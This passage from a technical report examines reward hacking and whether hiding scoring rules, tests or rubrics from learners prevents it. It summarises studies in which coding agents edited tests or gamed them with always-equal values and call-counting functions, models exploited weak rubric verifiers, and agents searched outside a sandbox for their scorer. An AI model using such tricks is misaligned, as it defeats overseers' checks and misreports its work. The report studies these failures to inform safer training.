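An ordinary robot policy observes none of these. Its inputs are camera images, readings of the robot's position and sometimes a written instruction, which describes the task but not the scoring. The value goes to the learning algorithm, the rule and the weights are in the scoring program, and the rater usually doesn't record the reasons. RECAP's one-word labels and the feedback that ENPIRE's coding agents read are exceptions. A policy built on a language model could also read the scoring rule if someone put it in the instruction.

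### Where the reward enters

Suppose a policy has adjustable parameters θ. Let P(τ) be the probability that it produces the episode τ, and R(τ) the total reward for that episode. The expected reward J is the sum of P(τ)·R(τ) over all possible episodes. Changing θ makes some episodes more likely and others less likely, but it doesn't change what any given episode earns. The gradient, which is the direction that raises J fastest, is therefore

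∇J = Σ ∇P(τ) · R(τ) = E[R(τ) · ∇ log P(τ)]

P(τ) is a product of the policy's choices and the world's responses to them. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the world's responses drop out because θ doesn't affect them. This leaves the policy-gradient formula:

∇J = E[R(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ)]

Here oₜ is what the policy observes at step t, and aₜ is the action it picks. The policy can base its choice only on what is to the right of the vertical bar, which doesn't include the reward. The reward appears outside the policy, as a multiplier. When an episode ends, the training computer takes the direction that would make the episode's actions more likely, multiplies it by the episode's reward, and adjusts θ by a small amount. This update uses only the reward's numerical value, so even the learning algorithm can work without the rule, weights or reasons behind that number.

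Q-learning separates the two in the same way. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Beyond Optimism*, give the standard formula, in which the reward r appears only in the update to the estimated value Q of an action:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, ·))

where α is the learning rate, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next state. Once training is over, the robot can pick the action with the highest Q without receiving any reward at all.

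### From 1% to even odds

A simplified update shows how quickly an exploit can spread. Suppose the policy chooses among a few whole behaviours, and each update multiplies the probability of behaviour b by exp(η·r(b)), where r(b) is its average score and η is the step size. The probabilities are then rescaled so that they add up to 1. After n updates, the odds of the exploit against the intended behaviour are

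(starting odds) × exp(η · n · (difference in scores))

If the policy tries the exploit 1% of the time and the intended behaviour 99% of the time, the odds of the exploit start at 1 to 99. If the exploit scores 1.0 and the intended behaviour scores 0.8, each update with a step size of 1 multiplies those odds by exp(0.2). The odds are even after n updates, when exp(0.2n) = 99, so n = ln(99)/0.2, or about 23.

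| Updates | Share of episodes with the exploit (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 7 |
| 20 | 36 |
| 23 | 50 |
| 30 | 80 |
| 40 | 97 |

This is the reweighting formula from the drawer experiment, applied in small steps, and it does not depend on whether the policy can observe the scores. Starting the exploit at 0.01% instead of 1% would only double the number of updates it needs to reach even odds, to 46. Narrowing the difference in scores helps more. If the intended behaviour scored 0.95, an exploit starting at 1% would need about 92 updates. An exploit that the policy never tries stays at zero.

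Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports a test of something similar in a small language model. The company asked the model to write stories about an ancient forest and rewarded it for using a secret word that the prompt never mentioned. Each run had one secret word and lasted 100 updates.

| Secret word | Stories with the word before training (%) | Updates until half the stories had it |
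|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47 | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31 | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16 | More than 100 (47.7% at update 100) |

Above a starting rate of about 1%, each doubling of the rate saved three to five updates. The simplified formula also predicts a fixed saving per doubling, 3.5 updates with the numbers above, but the close match is a coincidence because the step sizes and scores differ. The pattern is less regular for rare words. All the starting rates are multiples of 1/640, so they probably come from 640 stories, of which one would have contained "Tuesday". Real training also can't reinforce a word until the policy has produced it, and a word with a 0.16% rate would appear in about one in five batches of 128 stories.

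In further runs, the secret word competed with a visible task that had its own score. The word took over after 38 updates when the visible task was nearly impossible, and after 77 when the model could steadily improve at it. The evidence comes from a company blog and concerns a model with a billion parameters, and a robot's actions are harder to vary than words. Still, it shows directly that a learner can pick up a criterion it was never told about.

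### A worker who dislikes risk

The idea that secrecy prevents gaming comes from experience with people, where it has some support. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, analyse an employer who pays a worker for two tasks and wants effort on both. Only the worker knows which task is easier for them, and the employer sees only a noisy measure of performance on each.

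If both tasks pay the same published rate, a worker puts all their effort into the one they find easier. Paying more for the harder task would correct this, but the employer doesn't know which task that is for each worker. If workers can choose between contracts, each will pick the one that pays more for the task they find easier. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published linear pay rates gets both types of worker to put effort into both tasks.

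Under the opaque contract, a coin toss decides which task pays more, and the worker has to divide effort between the tasks without knowing the result. A worker who dislikes risk will spread the effort across both, so that less of the pay depends on the toss. Similarly, students who don't know the exam questions are safest revising the whole syllabus.

In the simplest version, the task that the coin picks pays a rate β and the other pays nothing. As long as the worker does some of each task, the difference in effort between the easy and the hard one is

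ln(λ) / (rβ)

where λ is how many times more costly effort is on the hard task, and r measures how much the worker dislikes risk. The table uses invented values of 1.5 for λ and 1 for β.

| Dislike of risk (r) | Effort on the easy task | Effort on the hard task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

Under an opaque contract, the employer has to pay the worker more to compensate for the extra risk. Ederer and colleagues show that some published contract does better unless three conditions all hold: the worker knows something about the tasks that the employer doesn't, the worker is sufficiently averse to risk, and the employer has a strong enough need for balanced effort. Even then, the opaque contract is better only in some cases, such as when the two tasks are almost equally hard for the worker. The comparison is also limited to simple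 linear pay, and Ederer and colleagues concede that a complicated published formula could give the worker the same incentives at a lower cost.

### A learner that responds only to averages

A standard robot learner maximises expected reward, so it has no dislike of risk and behaves like the worker in the first row of the table. Suppose the team secretly draws new weights for the scale and the rater before every episode. Half the time the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and half the time they are 0.5 and 0.5. If an episode scores s on the scale and h with the rater, its average reward is

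½ · (0.9s + 0.1h) + ½ · (0.5s + 0.5h) = 0.7s + 0.3h

Because the reward is only a multiplier in the policy gradient, the average update is the same as with fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The secret draw only adds noise. The litter arm would learn to leave a visible mug alone here, since 0.7 is below the threshold of 0.8 worked out earlier, but it would learn the same thing if those fixed weights were published.

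The equivalence is exact only if the draw doesn't depend on what the arm does and the update is proportional to the reward. Software that clips or rescales rewards can break it. A team could also make training risk-averse, for instance by rewarding each episode with the lower of its two possible totals. Binning the mug in view would then earn 0.55 and careful clearing 0.81, a much wider gap than the 0.73 and 0.83 under average weights. That protection would come from the new objective and would work just as well if the team disclosed the weights.

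### When hiding the rule backfires

Hiding a rule can also harm the people who set it. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a bank that approves or rejects loans according to a rule. Applicants can change their details to look better, at some cost. If the bank publishes its rule, it can predict how they will respond and set a stricter standard to allow for it. If it keeps the rule secret, applicants respond to the rule they infer from decisions they have seen.

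Suppose applicants with a true credit score of at least 0 will repay, and everyone is able and willing to inflate their score by up to 2 points to get a loan. The bank sets the bar at 2, so that only good applicants can reach it. If applicants wrongly believe the bar is at 1.9, those with true scores between 0 and 1.9 inflate their scores only to 1.9, and those between 1.9 and 2 do nothing because they think they have already passed. The bank therefore rejects every good applicant with a true score below 2, even though their guess was off by only 0.1. If they had guessed 2.1 instead, only those between 0 and 0.1 would have given up.

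The "price of opacity" is the bank's error rate with a secret rule minus its error rate with the same rule published. Ghalme and colleagues prove that this price is positive if

(share of applicants whose result changes) > 2 × (error rate with the published rule)

Every changed result goes from approval to rejection. The change is a new mistake if the applicant is good and corrects an old one if the applicant is bad. There can't be more corrections than errors under the published rule, so if the number of changed results is more than twice the number of those errors, most of the changes must be new mistakes.

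In a simulation with bell-shaped credit scores, secrecy raised the bank's error rate by about 50 percentage points when applicants had seen only a few decisions, and by about 30 points when they had seen a hundred, even though their guesses were by then very accurate. On 20,222 real loan requests, with simulated responses from the applicants, the increase fell from about 9 points to about 4 as the number of decisions they had seen rose to 4,096. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases in which secrecy reduced the error rate. Their condition assumes that the bank sets its rule as if applicants knew it, and a bank that could predict applicants' guesses would do better.

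Unlike a loan applicant, a robot in training can correct a bad guess over thousands of episodes. A planning robot that gets few attempts and has to work out from its instructions what will count as success is more like the applicant. If the team tightens a success classifier to exclude a known trick and keeps the new threshold secret, such a robot could narrowly miss the threshold on a job it was able to do.

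### Withholding the reward from the learner too

A reward hidden from the policy still reaches the learning algorithm. A team could also withhold some rewards from the update, which would hinder learning far more. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes a household robot that gets feedback only when its owner is home or a sensor is working. Spilling water is just as bad when the owner is out, but the robot gets no score for it. The robot shouldn't learn that all behaviour is equally good when nobody is watching, or that damaging the sensors is a good way to avoid low scores.

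Unobserved rewards can stop learning. In an example from *Beyond Optimism*, a learner starts near the left end of a corridor, with a small coin at that end and a large one at the far right. It observes a coin's value only if it first presses a button, which carries a penalty. Many algorithms assign a high value to anything untested until an observed reward shows otherwise. A learner using such an algorithm assigns both coins the same high value, so it takes the nearer one without pressing the button. It observes no reward, so its estimates don't change and it does the same thing in every episode.

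In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) give an algorithm that avoids this trap by using some episodes to find out which rewards it can observe. They prove a limit on how long it behaves badly that grows in proportion to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest non-zero chance of observing a reward. Showing rewards 5% of the time instead of always therefore makes the limit 20 times longer. In a simpler setting, they show that essentially no algorithm can avoid this dependence. In a small grid with rewards visible 5% of the time, their algorithm still found the best cautious policy, but learned much more slowly. It needed about 30% fewer steps when the researchers told it in advance how the monitoring worked.

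If the learner can never observe the reward for some action, the algorithm assumes that reward is as low as possible and avoids the action, even if the true reward is high. When the learner can never observe any rewards, any policy could be the best one, and *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls the problem "hopeless".

Withholding rewards from updates slows down an exploit, but it slows everything the robot is supposed to learn just as much. If only 5% of the updates in the earlier example used a reward, the exploit would take about 460 updates to reach even odds.

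### Exploits that need a plan

Hiding the rule can help prevent exploits that a policy is unlikely to find by random trial. Suppose a trick takes ten particular moves in a row, with four choices for each move. A policy that moved at random would perform it about once in a million episodes. In a training run of 5,000 episodes, the chance of it happening even once is roughly 0.5%, and the update cannot reinforce the trick until it happens.

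Learners can miss good behaviour for the same reason. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) trained a learner on a small grid where reaching a goal eight moves away earned 10 points and falling into a pit four moves away earned 5. Each step carried a small penalty, but reaching the goal still scored clearly higher. In all ten runs, the learner learned to fall into the pit, because doing so ended the episode before it could discover the goal. A learner might also miss an exploit if a smaller, closer reward ended the episode first.

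A policy that reads and reasons can find the exploit without trial and error. If its instructions say that the scale's reading is the score, it may work out that covering the mug with litter and binning the pile would raise its score, and do so in its first episode. Armstrong's block-pushing planner likewise needed no trial and error to block the camera. Keeping the scoring rule out of the instructions makes such a policy less likely to try the exploit, although the exploit would still earn the same reward.

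The reasons for a score can reveal even more than the scoring rule. If a rater writes "full marks, no mug in the bin" after an episode in which the mug was under the litter, the comment shows the policy that the rater doesn't see objects hidden there. But a policy that can read could also use accurate explanations to correct honest mistakes, and hiding the explanations prevents this. The rule may not stay secret, either. Ghalme and colleagues quote an earlier warning that outsiders can often learn a secret rule from its decisions, and a policy that retains its scores from thousands of attempts has many decisions to learn from.

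### Hidden rewards and held-out measures

The policy doesn't observe a hidden reward or a held-out measure, but only the hidden reward changes the policy. In the 23-update example, the average reward rises from 0.80 to 0.90 while the exploit spreads from 1% of episodes to 50%. The team would see the same rise if the robot were getting better at its job. Training raises the reward by any available means, so a high reward is weak evidence of how the robot achieved it.

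Suppose the exploit is hiding the mug under the litter, and an inspector empties the bin after 100 episodes at the start of training and after another 100 following the 23rd update. The inspector would find about one mug the first time and about 50 the second. This count stays informative because nothing in training pushes it down. If the team subtracted points for each mug found, the count would become part of the reward, and the robot could gain from any mug the inspector missed.

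A held-out measure can also become less reliable when a team uses it to choose between policies. Suppose 20 policies all have a true success rate of 80%, and the team tests each one 100 times. The best result will be about 87% on average, and the team will probably report it as the success rate of the policy it picked. Fresh trials of that policy would give about 80%.

The measure also has to avoid the reward's blind spots, which a second rater watching the same video would share.

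The team could publish a held-out measure without changing an ordinary policy, because no information about the measure reaches the policy or the update. If the policy can read and reason, the team also has to hide which episodes count as tests. Otherwise the robot could leave the mug alone whenever it expects someone to empty the bin.

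## Experiments on hiding scores, tests and criteria

Most experiments on hiding a score use language models, which write code, answer questions or move a symbol around a small grid. A brief search found no robot experiment that keeps the reward fixed and varies only the information the policy receives about it. Several of the language-model experiments test models that have already been trained, so the hidden score could not change their behaviour through training.

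### Hidden tests for coding agents

A coding agent usually gets a written task and automated tests for its code. If it can read the tests, it can write code that passes them without doing the task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often this happens, using tasks whose tests no honest solution can pass.

The researchers took hard programming problems from the established collection LiveCodeBench and repairs to real software from another, SWE-bench. Claude Sonnet 4 then altered the tests in two ways. The "one-off" version changes a single expected answer, so a function that should return 2 now has to return 3. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds a contradictory copy, so the same input has to produce both 2 and 3. For the software repairs, the researchers discarded any altered test that still passed with the known correct repair or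 with no repair at all. After quality checks, they had 349 repairs in each version and 103 programming problems. The agents were told to follow the written task and leave the tests alone, so every pass counted as cheating.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off software repairs and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off programming problems. Some agents edited the tests, which is reward tampering. Others gamed the tests without editing them. GPT-5 wrapped a value in code that made it count as equal to any text, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a function that counted its calls so it could give a different answer the second time.

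Hiding the tests for the software repairs cut cheating to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks, probably because tests contain details the written task leaves out. Read-only access was a compromise that restored honest performance and stopped agents from editing the tests, though they could still tailor their code to the tests they had read. It helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1. On the conflicting repairs, the Claude models did more than 79% of their cheating by editing tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods.

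The near-zero figure counts successful cheating, and agents can hardly satisfy a contradiction in tests they haven't seen, so it doesn't show that hiding the tests made them less willing to cheat. According to a footnote in *ImpossibleBench*, most of the attempts that still passed seem to have come from code written to cope with unexpected tests, and it is debatable whether that is cheating.

The experiment also didn't train the agents. If a team trained a policy on hidden tests with flaws like these, any code that happened to pass would earn reward and become more common. The models are all from 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

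### Telling the agent more

Zhong and colleagues also reduced cheating by giving agents more information. In their loosest instruction, they asked the agent to implement the function as specified and pass all the tests. In the strictest, they told it to look for flawed tests, to stop and explain if it found any, and not to shape its code to pass them. They prohibited changing the tests in both.

In a separate experiment on the software repairs, the instructions were already strict, and the agent could also submit a phrase that flagged the task for a human and ended the run.

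| Change | Conflicting tasks | Model | Cheating before (%) | Cheating after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Programming problems | GPT-5 | 92 | 1 |
| Stricter instructions | Programming problems | o3 | Over 85 | 33 |
| Stricter instructions | Software repairs | GPT-5 | 66 | 54 |
| Stricter instructions | Software repairs | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55 | 50 |
| Option to flag the task | Software repairs | GPT-5 | 54 | 9 |
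| Option to flag the task | Software repairs | o3 | 49 | 12 |

The stricter instructions had no significant effect on honest performance on the programming problems, and the option to flag a task reduced honest performance relatively little on the software repairs. That option reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1 than for the two OpenAI models.

The strict instruction specified what agents should do when the tests and the written task disagreed. It revealed nothing about the tests, which the agents could already read. The option to flag also let them do something other than try again. Without it, agents could submit up to ten times, with feedback on each failure. On average across the models, allowing repeated submissions raised honest success from 80% to 83% and cheating from 33% to 38%.

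A team that leaves the tests visible has to monitor for any remaining cheating. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models read the records of agents that had cheated. The models caught 86–89% of the cases on the programming problems but only 42–65% on the software repairs. In one case they missed, the cheating agent, Claude Opus 4.1, had justified its code as preserving "backward compatibility".

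### Dropping criteria at random

Other experiments do train the model on criteria it isn't shown. They use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria with which a language model grades answers to open-ended questions. The reward is the share of the total weight that an answer earns:

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here each w is the weight of a criterion, and s is 1 if the judge decides that the answer meets that criterion and 0 otherwise.

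A fixed rubric rewards the same habits at every training step. For example, a model can satisfy "well-organized" by opening every answer with a tidy summary, whatever the answer contains. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random part of the rubric from the reward at each step. At a dropout rate of 50%, about half the criteria count at each step, chosen at random each time, and at least three always remain. The same criteria apply to all 16 answers to a question, so their scores stay comparable.

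GPT-4o mini judged the answers during training. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded answers to questions from separate benchmarks. The reference judge cost 20 times as much, and its grades did not affect the updates. In the largest medical run without dropout, the reference judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o mini's score for the same answers kept rising, to 72%.

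The table gives the reference judge's average score late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

| Model size (billion parameters) | Subject | No dropout (%) | About 30% dropped (%) | About 50% dropped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 | Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 | Medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 | Science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 | Medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
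| 1.7 | Science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In the largest science runs, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak when half the criteria were dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. In the medical runs, dropping about 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because too few remained to describe a good answer.

Nearly every figure comes from a single training run. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter medical model with half the criteria dropped, which the team trained twice. The run in the table averaged 26.2%, but the other averaged 23.1%, no better than the model without dropout. Gains of one to three points are therefore weak evidence. The gains of six to seven points on science are harder to dismiss, and the 50% run kept its lead when the team trained for longer.

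Yang and colleagues also tried dropping similar criteria together, so that a near-copy of a dropped criterion couldn't keep rewarding the same habit. This scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than dropping criteria separately, but the 2.8-point gain depends on which pair of medical runs is compared. In the other pair, dropping criteria separately scored about a point higher.

### Secrecy or a different reward?

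*Rubric Dropout* can't isolate the effect of hiding criteria from the model, because its method changes only the reward calculation. It drops criteria at random without showing the model which ones will count, but the model gets the same questions with and without dropout. A test of secrecy would keep the random dropping and print the surviving criteria in the question for half the runs.

The team also tested a method that gives more weight to the criteria on which answers to a question differ most. This method also changes the reward at every step without telling the model, but its average score on the medical task was 27.0%, below the 28.2% for a fixed rubric. This result, again from one run, doesn't support the idea that an unpredictable reward is enough by itself.

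Randomly dropping criteria resembles secretly drawing new weights before every episode, which leaves the average update unchanged when updates are proportional to the reward. Yang and colleagues derive the same result for dropout and suggest that dropout works through the noise it adds. Suppose one answer beats the others by 4 points on a single criterion, and another beats them by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of counting, both answers lead by 2 points on average. The first answer's lead is either 0 or 4, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second's has a standard deviation of 1. A broad improvement therefore gives a steadier signal than a trick aimed at one criterion.

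Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition rather than an established explanation. Their training algorithm divides each score by the spread of scores in its group. That spread depends on which criteria remain, so the average update may change as well.

Dropout can't remove an exploit that scores at least as well as the intended behavior on every criterion. Hiding the mug under wrappers beats careful clearing on the scale and ties with it on the rater's score, so careful clearing never scores higher, whichever score the team drops.

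### A better judge with an incomplete rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tested whether a more accurate judge would solve the problem. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on medical and science questions. The model saw only the question, while a second model, the verifier, applied the rubric and produced the reward. Before training, the weak verifier (GPT-4o mini) agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of medical and 76% of science criteria, and the strong verifier (GPT-OSS-120B) agreed on 92% of both.

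Every 25 training steps, the team calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria the verifier had newly credited were rejected by all three panel members.

| Verifier | Subject | New credit that the panel rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | 39, rising to 65 |
| Weak | Science | 63, rising to 75 |
| Strong | Medicine | 15–21, with no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 19–28, with no upward trend |

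The model therefore learned to exploit the weak verifier without reading the rubric. Larger 14- and 32-billion-parameter models did the same in the medical task. The weak verifier might accept an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, or credit a claim that the answer implied but never stated. The strong verifier made similar kinds of mistake, but about a seventh as many.

Another measurement shows that the model learned the hidden criteria through its training updates. The team put the rubric in the trained model's prompt, collected its answers, and calculated how much less likely the model was to write them without the rubric. A difference near zero means that the model answers almost as if it had read the rubric, even when it hasn't. The difference shrank throughout training with the strong verifier, but with the weak one it stopped shrinking or grew again partway through,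 at about the time the panel's scores peaked. The rubric was never in the prompt during training, so the runs can't show whether including it would have reduced or increased the exploitation.

Medical training with the strong verifier also had a problem that greater accuracy couldn't fix. The three panel models preferred the trained model's answers to the base model's on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the base model's on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

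Gaps in the rubrics are the likely cause. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for containing something, and under 9% rewarded them for being correct or avoiding a fault. A model could raise its score by adding facts and disclaimers, with little penalty for errors or padding. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this evidence is correlational. The judges that didn't use the rubric were also language models, so people might have rated the answers differently.

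The litter arm's scale has the same imbalance, because it adds reward for anything the arm puts in the bin and subtracts none when that item should have stayed on the table.

### Scores that measure without training

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced a set of small grid environments that give an agent two scores. The agent observes its reward but not the second score, a performance function that measures how well it does what the designers want. The paper acknowledges some of its problems could be called unfair, because they evaluate the agent on a function it doesn't observe.

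*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converts these environments into text for language models. It calls the performance score the "hidden reward", but the score is a held-out measure. Because it never updates the agent, it reveals failures but doesn't cause or prevent them.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) describes the scoring for Absent Supervisor, an environment with a short route across a forbidden tile and a longer route around it. Crossing the tile always lowers performance by 30 points, but it lowers reward by 30 points only when a supervisor is present, which is in half the episodes. GPT-5-mini, without any training on the task, averaged a reward of 28.1 and a performance of 13.4. The gap of 14.7 is just under the 15 points expected if an agent crosses the tile in every episode, since the reward leaves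 out the 30-point penalty in half of them.

Çağatan and Zhao call this specification gaming, but the models took the short route whether or not the supervisor was there, so they weren't taking advantage of its absence. The prompts listed the grid, the recent moves and the available actions, but not the goal, rules or reward values. A model that received neither score may simply have misunderstood the task.

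A model can also score well because it misunderstands its environment. In an environment that tests whether an agent resists being switched off, one model did very well because it mistook the switch-off tile for an item to collect.

The training runs are better evidence because the reward did change the models in them. Çağatan and Zhao trained four models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. In Boat Race, an agent should complete laps but earns reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction. The two largest models learned to step back and forth over one tile. Their reward reached about 22, but their performance ended near zero, compared with about 50 for completing laps. In Absent Supervisor, the largest model reached a reward of about 40 and a performance of about 25. Both figures had started at about −63, so training also improved the true outcome, much as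 it did in the drawer experiment.

Neither larger models nor longer memory removed these exploits, and prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the exploit in Absent Supervisor. The models found a rewarding shortcut early and then rarely tried anything else.

Stating the goal helped only partly. An untrained model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, had a performance of −9 in Boat Race, which rose to 22 when the prompt told it to complete laps. A version of the same model that reasons at length before answering reached 48 without being told the goal.

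### One bit about the hidden score

Gallego gave agents some information about the hidden performance function. After every three episodes, a language model reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions for the next three. One version received only the rewards. The other also received a warning for each dangerous step, but the warning didn't explain the danger or its size.

The table shows the median performance over three runs, after three rounds. The models' parameters never changed.

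| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with warnings | Claude Sonnet 4.6, without | Gemini 3 Flash, with warnings | Gemini 3 Flash, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side Effects | 43 | 35 | 43 | 35 |
| Off Switch | 42 | 38 | 14 | 14 |
| Absent Supervisor | 25 | 17 | 41 | 41 |
| Boat Race | 20 | −10 | 20 | 12 |
| Whisky and Gold | 44 | 44 | 44 | 44 |

The warnings helped in six of the ten comparisons and made no difference in the other four. With three runs each, the difference in any one comparison is uncertain.

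Gallego also argues that reviewing only the reward encourages reward hacking, and cites Boat Race as evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 20 there with fixed instructions, and −10 when it rewrote the instructions using the reward alone. But its observed reward also fell, from 10 to −5. Reward hacking should raise the observed reward, so the drop looks more like the result of a bad guess about the task.

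Whoever gives the warnings also has to know what is dangerous. The warnings don't have to be perfect. When half of all safe steps also triggered a warning, performance fell by 15% on average, although it fell by 59% in Absent Supervisor. Once the agent learns from the warnings, the performance function behind them is no longer a fully held-out measure.

### From language models to robots

None of these experiments involves a robot, so any application to one is a judgement about which mechanisms it shares.

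The results from training are the most relevant to a policy that only turns camera images and joint readings into movements. Like such a policy, the model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained couldn't read its rubric, but it still learned to satisfy a faulty verifier. CriticHack's arm similarly learned to open the wrong drawer. The lesson about incomplete criteria probably applies too, since a robot's reward often counts what it moved but not what it disturbed. Rubric Dropout might help a robot whose reward combines many criteria, but it would have little to drop from a reward based on a scale and one rater.

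The results on hidden tests and strict instructions probably don't apply to that kind of policy. It has no test file to read, and it can't follow an instruction to stop when the scale conflicts with the task. A team could program it to stop under specific conditions, but would have to anticipate them.

A robot directed by a language model is different because the model can read about the scoring and plan around it. ENPIRE's coding agents are the closest example, since they write code to improve a robot's score. Hiding the test episodes or making the scoring code read-only would probably limit some exploits in ENPIRE, but it would also hinder honest work if the scoring rules help clarify the task. Hidden tests also have to be inaccessible to the agents, because some agents have already searched outside a sandbox for their scorer.

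The option to flag a task may be the easiest to transfer. The litter robot could be told to leave anything that might not be litter and ask a person about it, which would give it an alternative to binning the mug. It would still have to recognise the mug as doubtful, and it would need a person to answer. If the language model only chooses the goals and a separate policy moves the arm, only the language model receives the instruction, and any training of the arm's policy would still follow the reward.

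An experiment could separate these effects by training the same arm on the same flawed scale in two sets of runs. In one set, the language model's instructions would explain how the scale affects the reward, and in the other they would describe only the task. The team would repeat both sets with the policy's parameters frozen. After each episode, an inspector who didn't know which set it came from would empty the bin and count the mugs.

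## What isolation leaves unsolved

If the inspector keeps finding mugs in the bin, improving the sandbox may not solve the problem. A sandbox can make some behaviours impossible, as a cap on force does, and confine the effects of the rest. But training still pushes the robot toward the highest-scoring behaviour that remains possible, and a cell around the table doesn't change the score for binning the mug.

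Protecting the scoring equipment changes some scores. Suppose pressing on the scale earns the litter arm 1.5, binning the mug earns 1.0 and careful clearing earns 0.8. Once the team shields the scale, pressing earns nothing and binning the mug scores highest. Careful clearing scores highest only when the team has dealt with every exploit that earns more than 0.8.

### Proxies that can't mislead

Skalse and colleagues ask whether a designer could choose a proxy that never leads training astray. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

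J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

where J is a policy's expected total reward. Moving from π to π′ would then raise the proxy and lower the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

In one example, a household robot decides which of three rooms to clean. Each room has a reward, and the robot's total is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans.

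| True rewards (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy rewards | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes |

With a proxy of 1, 0, 0, cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although two clean rooms are worth more than one. In the last row, the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone (worth 3). The two safe proxies also leave out information, but these omissions never reverse a ranking.

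These answers assume that the robot always cleans the same rooms. If it can choose rooms at random, the proxy in the first row fails too. A robot that always cleans only the attic has a proxy score of 1 and a true score of 1. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times out of ten has a proxy score of 0.9 and a true score of 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over the set of all stochastic policies, meaning those that may choose at random, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same score or the two rank all policies identically. The reason is that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum,

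J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

where F(s, a) is how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Random choice lets a policy change these frequencies by small amounts in many directions. Unless the two rewards increase in exactly the same direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other.

The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, but nothing about what effects the actions have. It therefore still holds when a wall around the robot changes those effects. Considering only policies with nearly the highest proxy score doesn't avoid the problem either.

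The usual reply is that the definition is too strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if training would never move between the two policies in question. Skalse and colleagues accept that it arguably is, and say that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes might in principle solve climate change instead, which would score badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward, but it is very unlikely to discover how. Laidlaw and colleagues object that almost no practical reward could pass the test, so it can't be used to tell a reasonable proxy from a bad one.

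### Staying close to a trusted policy

The definition that Laidlaw and colleagues prefer, introduced earlier, asks only for a correlation between the proxy and the true reward under a trusted reference policy. Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the gain in true reward:

gain in true reward ≥ [m − √((1 − r²) · χ²)] / r

As before, r is the correlation, m is the gain in proxy reward, and χ² measures how much the new policy's states and actions differ from the reference policy's. Both gains are in standard deviations. If the right-hand side is above zero, the new policy is better than the reference policy.

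Suppose the correlation is 0.9, and the reference arm bins the mug in 1% of episodes. A new policy bins it in 50%. Counting whole episodes, χ² is at least

0.5²/0.01 + 0.5²/0.99 − 1 ≈ 24

and the square root in the formula is about 2.1. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing unless the scale's average score has risen by more than 2.1 standard deviations. For a policy that bins the mug in 2% of episodes, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 0.04, so the limit does much more to discourage a large change in behaviour than a small one.

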